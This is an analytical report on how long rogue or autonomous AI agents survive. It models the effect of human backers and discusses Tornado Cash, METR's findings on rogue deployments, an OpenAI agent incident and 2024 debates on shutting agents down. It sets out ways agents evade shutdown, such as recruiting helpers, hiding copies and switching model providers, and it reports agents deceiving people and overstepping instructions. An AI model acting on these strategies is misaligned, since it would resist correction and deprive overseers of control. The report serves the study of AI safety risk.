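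Tornado Cash shows how long a program can outlast action against its developers. It runs on the Ethereum blockchain and mixes many users' cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily tell who paid whom. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its main contracts, the code that holds and pays out the money.

The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. Dutch police arrested one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, the same week, and in 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to 64 months in prison. In August 2025, an American jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two other charges.

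The contracts kept working throughout. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had no authority to sanction them, because code that nobody controls can't be owned. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The services around the contracts were easier to stop. Soon after the sanctions began, GitHub suspended the developers' accounts, and Circle, which issues USDC, froze coins at the listed addresses.

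Unlike Tornado Cash or Conficker, an agent has a daily bill. Thousands of computers store the Tornado Cash contracts as part of running Ethereum, and each user pays a fee for their own transaction. If nobody used the contracts for a year, there would be no bill and they would still work. If an agent's backer goes to prison and leaves it $600, the agent lasts about 14 months at the idle rate of $1.44 a day, or 40 days at Sami's rate of $15 a day.

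A rich launcher could pay an agent's running costs in advance. Ten years would cost about $5,300 at the idle rate or $54,750 at Sami's rate, the second of which is slightly more than Andreessen gave Truth Terminal. But the agent would probably break long before it had spent the money, because nothing guarantees that it will keep working with its model provider and the websites it visits. Tornado Cash can go years without repairs because the blockchain it runs on is designed to keep old contracts working.

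The prosecutions also show what kind of involvement the law may punish. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the case against the developers rested less on their having written the code than on their work to keep the service running, which prosecutors saw as operating a regulated business. If courts treated agents the same way, a backer who pays the bills and fixes faults would run a greater legal risk than a launcher who has abandoned the agent. That would give cautious launchers a reason to give up control, leaving an agent that nobody can correct. California's rule on autonomy avoids part of this problem because it also applies to people who developed or modified the AI.

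### What a backer can undo

Authorities and companies can also try to stop an agent without reaching its backer, by acting through its hosts, model providers or payments, or by exploiting a flaw in its software. A backer can help the agent recover from all of these, but not equally well.

**Hosts.** A host can delete an agent's server in seconds once it knows what is running there. Finding out is harder, because an agent that harms nobody looks like any other small program that calls a language model. A backer with a copy of the agent's files can recover from a deleted server more easily than from any other loss. An agent without a backer would need to have another account or copy ready beforehand.

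**Model providers.** A provider can close the agent's account or refuse requests that seem to come from it. MJ Rathbun's operator used several providers, so a refusal by one would have changed little. If all the leading providers refused, a backer could still switch to an open-weight model, which would cost more and be less capable. Cooperation between providers would therefore weaken many agents but not stop all of them.

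**Payments.** A bank can cancel a card. Cryptocurrency is generally harder to block, but the Polish agent and Conway's automatons used USDC, a coin issued by a company. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that Circle and Tether, the two largest issuers of such coins, freeze them when authorities ask them to enforce sanctions. A backer can replace the frozen money but can't unfreeze it. If a government put the agent on a sanctions list, sending it more money could become a crime, and backers who use their own names would probably be the first to stop.

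**Software flaws.** Many agents run on the same program, so one serious flaw could let somebody disable thousands of them, regardless of who hosts or pays for them. Such an attack would also affect ordinary assistants using the program, and even the police need legal authority to interfere with other people's computers. A backer can install a fix and restore the agent from a backup, much as Emotet's operators rebuilt their network after police dismantled it.

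The order in which authorities act also matters. If they delete an agent's servers in March and identify its backer in June, the backer has three months to start it again. If they reach the backer first, the agent may keep running for a while on its remaining money, but nobody will replace the next server it loses.

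## How much longer a backed agent survives

Having a backer exposes an agent to arrests, lawsuits and lost interest, but it also lets the agent recover from failures that would otherwise end it. The argument that backed agents last longer has three premises:

1. An agent stops for good when any one of its needs fails and nobody restores it.
2. A backer makes such failures rarer or reverses them.
3. An unsupported agent of equal ability can't do this for itself.

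### Testing the premises

It can be hard to tell when an agent has stopped for good. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 post written at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, points out that an agent could hibernate on people's own computers and spread again if it persisted in just one place. But a hibernating agent needs something to wake it. If its files are on a forgotten disk with no timer running, only a person can restart it, most likely a backer who kept the files. An agent with ten copies can also lose nine and keep running. So the premise is true of an agent's last copy, if nobody is going to restart it.

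Backers can prevent or reverse failures, as they did with the allowance that kept the OpenLife agents running and the patches to Spore.fun's launch procedure. But they also cause failures when they install faulty updates, put ten servers on one credit card, or leave records that lead investigators to the agent. Backing therefore lengthens an agent's life only if the backer reverses more fatal failures than they cause.

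The third premise is false as stated. Without a backer's help, agents have found another way to read their mail, opened accounts under false names and used stolen passwords. But an equally capable agent with a backer can do all of that too, and its backer can deal with some of the remaining failures, such as a stopped timer or a bank's demand to see a live face. The argument requires only that a backer can fix some failures that the agent can't. Better models will reduce the number of such failures, but skill doesn't help with all of them.

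The argument also assumes that both agents face the same dangers. If a company searches harder for its own escaped model, the backed agent will outlast that model by even more, but the extra difference won't be due to its backer.

### A simple model

How much longer a backed agent lasts depends on how often it fails, how many of those failures the backer can fix, and how long the backer stays. The model below combines these factors, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

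Suppose an agent has fatal failures, meaning those it can't fix itself, at a rate *h*. A backer reverses a share *r* of them. The backer leaves at a rate *q*, and the agent then continues without a backer.

While the backer is there, two events can end the arrangement. One is a fatal failure that the backer doesn't reverse, which happens at a rate of h(1 − r). The other is the backer's departure, at rate q. The average wait for whichever comes first is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates. The chance that the departure comes first is q divided by the same sum, and in that case the agent has one unsupported life left, which lasts 1/h on average. Adding these together gives:

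> expected life = 1/(h(1 − r) + q) + [q/(h(1 − r) + q)] × (1/h)

Suppose an agent has a fatal failure every 40 days on average, its backer reverses nine out of ten, and the backer stays for an average of a year. The supported period then lasts about 191 days on average. There is a 52% chance that it ends because the backer leaves, in which case the agent survives another 40 days on average. This adds about 21 days to the overall average, so the backed agent lasts about 212 days, or 5.3 times as long as the unsupported agent's 40.

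Many agents would stop well before the average survival time. Half of the agents without backers would stop within 28 days, and only 8% would reach day 100, compared with 66% of the backed agents. After a year, 17% of the backed agents would still be running, compared with only about one in 9,000 of those without backers.

The table gives the expected life in days for other backers, with a fatal failure still occurring every 40 days on average.

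| Share of fatal failures the backer reverses | Backer stays 30 days on average | Backer stays one year | Backer stays three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 51 | 73 | 77 |
| Nine in ten | 65 | 212 | 304 |
| All | 70 | 405 | 1,135 |

The bottom row is the limit as r approaches 1. A backer who can fix everything keeps the agent running for as long as they stay. After they leave, the agent lasts the 40 days it would have lasted without a backer. With a one-year backer, it survives for 365 + 40 = 405 days.

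A backer needs both skill and patience to extend an agent's life by much. A backer who can fix any failure but leaves after a month adds 30 days, while one who stays for three years but can fix only half the failures adds 37. This suggests that a hobbyist who launches an agent on a whim would help it much more by checking on it every week for a year.

#### If the agent stops when the backer leaves

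Some agents can't outlast their backers. If the backer unplugs the home computer when leaving, or cancels the card that pays for everything, the second half of the formula no longer applies. The expected life in the example falls from 212 days to 191, and the limit falls from 405 to 365. The loss is small because the agent would have lasted only another 40 days without its backer. It would be much larger for an agent that could keep itself running for years.

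#### If income covers costs

An agent that earns enough to cover its costs has one less cause of failure, whether or not it has a backer. If this halves the rate of fatal failures, to one every 80 days, the unsupported agent lasts 80 days and the backed one about 306. The gap grows from 172 days to 226, but the backed agent now lasts 3.8 times as long as the unsupported one, down from 5.3.

The advantage keeps shrinking as agents get more reliable. If fatal failures came once every 1,000 days, the unsupported agent would last 1,000 days and the backed one about 1,317. The gain is small because most of these backers would leave before anything needed fixing. A backer therefore matters most to an agent that breaks often and earns little, like most of the agents people have run so far.

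#### What the model leaves out

The backer in the model never does any harm. A more realistic backer would cause some fatal failures, and would shorten the agent's life if they caused them more often than they reversed them. In the example, the backer reverses a fatal failure every 44 days on average, so a backer would have to be quite careless or unlucky to cause them more often than that.

The model also treats failures as random and unrelated to the backer's departure. But money doesn't run out at random, and a backer is most likely to leave just after something has gone badly wrong, when fixing it would be expensive or the police have contacted the backer. A single event can then remove both the agent's server and the only person who would have replaced it. The model therefore probably overestimates how long backed agents survive.

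There is very little data to check the model against. With the example's rates, and with backers who stayed throughout, all six agents in a group would get through twelve weeks without a permanent stop about 28% of the time. OpenLife's six agents did so, which is compatible with the model but just as compatible with many other rates.

### When the two agents are not equally able

The assumption that backed and unsupported agents are equally able may be badly wrong for the agents that worry people most. An unsupported agent would last as long as the backed one in the example if its fatal failures came 212 days apart instead of 40. A model that had escaped from a leading laboratory might manage that, because it could be better at repairing its own code and could steal the money, passwords and computing time that a law-abiding backer would have to obtain legally. A private backer can pay to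 use the best hosted models, but can't run a model that its developer hasn't made available.

An escaped model of that kind would also need much more hardware. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, guessed in the comments under *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* that the weights of such a model might take up 5 terabytes even when compressed, and that the model would need eight to twelve machines with eight H100 processors each. At May 2026 prices, those machines would cost about $3,800 to $9,200 a day. An agent would have to earn or steal more each day than the OpenLife researchers gave each of their agents for the first six weeks.

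Fictional forecasts have explored how the two kinds of agent would differ. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several scenarios in which an AI goes rogue and copies itself freely across rented servers. Its author was preparing an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in the form of a story. In that version, uncontrolled copying begins in mid-2026 with agents that are not very clever. Agent-4, a far stronger model, escapes from its developer in October 2027 after finding out that the company plans to shut it down and use a safer one. The scenarios are fictional, and the author says the comparison doesn't try to judge which is most plausible. The distinction is still useful because human support could largely determine how long the early agents last but make hardly any difference to Agent-4.

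#### What METR found inside AI companies

A rogue agent can outlast a backed one only if it survives its first weeks, when it is probably still on its developer's machines. METR studied that stage in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them.

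METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs by itself without any human knowing or permitting it. But they couldn't have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as it was easy to check whether each step had worked. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves, all of which an agent needs if people are looking for it.

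In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin says these weaknesses matter so much because an agent that is trying to stay hidden for weeks has to complete a long chain of steps without one serious mistake, and its records have to be consistent if anybody investigates. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

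David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model. He thought that a real one that attempted anything substantial would be caught within days, or weeks at most, and that people could then undo most of what it had done. That is shorter than the 40 days in the example, even though the company would be giving the agent the best hardware in the world.

The same models were poor at earning money. According to 80,000 Hours, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access and told it to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. Four days is a short time to start a business, so the test is weak evidence of what the model could have earned in a year, but an agent evading shutdown might not have that long.

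METR also found that when a task was hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish it or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra compute to finish a task has little reason to keep running once the task is over.

That summer, OpenAI's agents broke through one system after another for two months before anybody realised what they were doing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The messages that Wijk and colleagues studied, from 26 June to 13 July, cover only the end of that period. Two months is much longer than Rein expected a rogue model to last at Anthropic, but there was no active investigation for most of that time, and METR had concluded that agents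 couldn't hide from one. The agents didn't get back in after Hugging Face locked them out.

An agent inside a company may therefore face a very uneven risk of being stopped. It has free compute, working credentials and a department that maintains the machines until somebody checks what it is doing, at which point it may lose everything in an afternoon. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months of its report, so its findings describe the models of early 2026 better than those of late 2026.

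#### Agents that find their own helpers

An agent that starts without a backer might find one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists recruiting human assistance as a sign that an AI system is acquiring resources it isn't authorized to use, along with accessing restricted services and obtaining higher permissions.

With the model's earlier numbers, an agent that looks for human backers would live about 98 days on average, compared with 40 without them. This assumes that an unsupported agent finds a new backer once every 100 days on average, and looks for another whenever one leaves. It has a 29% chance of finding the first before a fatal failure stops it, but agents that find one last so much longer that they raise the average.

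Nobody knows how realistic one helper in 100 days is. The agents in the British tests that Transformer describes tried deception, which works only until the helper sees through it. Truth Terminal won over its creator by being funny, which worked for much longer, but he was already paying attention to it. An agent that strangers know only as the escaped property of an AI company would have to be more persuasive than Truth Terminal, or find somebody who liked the idea of helping it escape.

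### The 2024 argument over shutting down rogue AI

Two years before these incidents, people in AI safety were already arguing over whether anyone could get rid of a rogue agent once it had spread. The discussion under *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* is a good record of their positions. The post is about agents capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that they can copy themselves, pay for their own computers and adjust when people try to stop them. It treats survival as a question of income. If a graphics processor costs $1 an hour and an agent can reliably earn that much, the agent can pay for itself and then for its copies. The post argues that people could then never fully eradicate such agents, and that governments need a treaty before that happens.

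A sceptical commenter thought rogue agents were the wrong thing to worry about. They would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to avoid being found. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less compute. If they grew big enough to spend large sums, the police would notice, and the more work they did, the easier they would be to detect. The commenter thought it would be hard to stop them from committing crimes for money but fairly easy to stop them from spending the proceeds on compute. Meanwhile, humans would be deliberately giving sensitive work to millions of other models, any of which might be misaligned.

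Greenblatt agreed that rogue agents were not very alarming in themselves, but he worried about what would happen if the world decided to slow AI development. Companies are easy to regulate because they have employees and offices, which agents scattered across the internet lack. Agents that kept improving while the laboratories paused might overtake them. He guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. He also doubted that anyone could easily deny them compute, because that would mean controlling who rents or buys ordinary servers. The sceptic replied that a world able to pause AI development could also severely restrict rogue agents.

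Another participant took a middle position, arguing that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to eliminate completely if they worked in many separate groups, as insurgents and criminal hackers do. Some could also use human intermediaries. But the participant thought they would never control more than a small share of the world's processors and could not compete with a well-funded company. Someone else said they had rented three machines with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. At 2026 prices, those machines would cost $1,440 to $2,304 a day, so an agent that managed to sign up would still need about a hundred times Sami's allowance to pay for them.

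There was also disagreement over whether people would try to hunt down autonomous AIs. One commenter put the chance that humanity would hunt them all down at only about 60%, because no law the commenter knew of prohibited such agents, dozens of countries would have to cooperate, and the public might not care as long as the agents caused no obvious harm. Without such a hunt, an agent that left people alone could last a long time with or without a backer.

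#### Competition from agents with owners

One comment on the post anticipated the worry that backed agents would drive down pay. The commenter expected companies to be the first to run agents that earn a profit, rent their own servers and start their own copies, while the owners could still switch off any that malfunction. The resulting competition would push the price of AI services down to the cost of the compute, leaving an agent with no owner without the income to keep running.

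The argument is probably right about routine work, where one agent's output is as good as another's. It is weaker for work where buyers care who the seller is, and it doesn't apply to theft.

#### What has happened since

By the end of 2026, the technical obstacles looked smaller than in 2024, partly because of the self-replication study of May 2026, but the economic obstacles had hardly changed. No agent is publicly known to have kept itself going for long on legal earnings from ordinary work.

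The Hugging Face incident supports the sceptic's view that the models that needed watching were the ones companies run on purpose. But OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for so long that the doubts about whether people would react competently also look justified.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk.

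Under such a law, a rogue agent on its developer's servers would lose its model as soon as the company obeyed the order. A backed agent that called the same model would also stop, but only until its backer switched it to another model.

Nobody has yet had to shut down a large population of rogue agents, so the main disagreement of 2024 is still open.

### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

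Alexey Turchin argues in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* that an escaped AI would be slow because its tasks conflict. He describes it as just another AI start-up with extra burdens. It has to hide from humans and other AIs, improve itself to have any advantage over its rivals, and gather money, allies and computing power. But large training runs and large sums of money are hard to hide, and an agent that spends its time earning isn't improving. It could take turns, hiding for a month and earning the next, but it would lose time to competitors that don't have to hide.

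A powerful human partner removes most of the conflict. Turchin fears an escaped AI less than one that pretends to be aligned and makes a pact with the owner of a large AI company, in which each helps the other gain power. The owner already has data centres, staff and a legal reason to train large models, so the AI can do openly what an escaped one would have to hide. The owner would count as a backer even if they were wrong about the AI's goals.

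A reader of the essay objected that large training runs are not hard to keep secret, and mentioned SSI and Thinking Machines, two young AI companies that had published no details of theirs. Turchin conceded the point but replied that whoever supplies their data centres presumably knows who the customer is. That reply seems right, and it makes the human partner more important. The two companies can keep their training secret because they don't have to hide their identity from a supplier. A rogue AI would have to, so it would need somebody to sign the lease for it.

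Turchin gives no evidence that such a pact exists. The signs he suggests, such as billionaires saying in public that superintelligence is good and its risks are acceptable, would be just as common if the billionaires simply believed it. But the argument about conflicting tasks doesn't depend on the pact. It also applies, to a lesser degree, to smaller backers, because an agent whose backer pays the rent can spend all its time on something else.

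It also applies only to an AI with ambitious goals. An agent whose only goal is to keep running doesn't need a training run or a lot of money, so it can stay small, which is also the easiest way to hide.

### Surviving, growing and doing harm

Keeping one agent alive on a home computer is cheap, but every new copy adds another bill, so growing is expensive. Somebody willing to spend $1,000 a day, a great deal for a private person, could support 66 agents at Sami's rate of $15 a day each.

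In the alternative scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, rogue agents multiply to about 100,000 by November 2026, after somebody releases a capable model with open weights. At $15 a day each, they would cost $1.5 million a day. The registry of automatic payments that the Polish experimenter examined in August had sales of about $32,000 in a month, which would pay for half an hour of running 100,000 agents. November 2026 has passed without any public sign of such a population. The scenario predicted this growth too early, but it correctly expected agents to act outside human control on the open internet in the summer of 2026.

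Running more copies also makes an agent easier to find. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance per day of leading investigators to the whole group. A single copy would last 1,000 days on average, but a group of a hundred would last only about ten. A backer can pay for more copies and replace some that hosts delete, but paying for a hundred copies leaves a hundred times as many invoices as paying for one. An agent may therefore last longer with a few well-hidden copies than with many.

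How much harm an agent does depends only loosely on how long it survives or how much it grows. Sami lasted for months and mostly wrote essays, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage there within days. The Rogue Replication Timeline also distinguishes agents by their goals, with about 70% trying to make money, 20% engaged in cyberwarfare, 7% pursuing miscellaneous goals, and 3% aiming to cause destruction. That last group would still number 3,000, but the timeline's proportions are invented.

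How much a longer life adds to the danger depends on the kind of harm. A break-in may take an afternoon, so an agent with 40 days already has ample time for one, and a backer who extends that to 212 days hardly changes the danger. Fraud that relies on slowly winning people's trust takes months. The unsupported agent from the example would have about a one in 90 chance of lasting the six months that such a scheme might need, and a backed one about a 44% chance.
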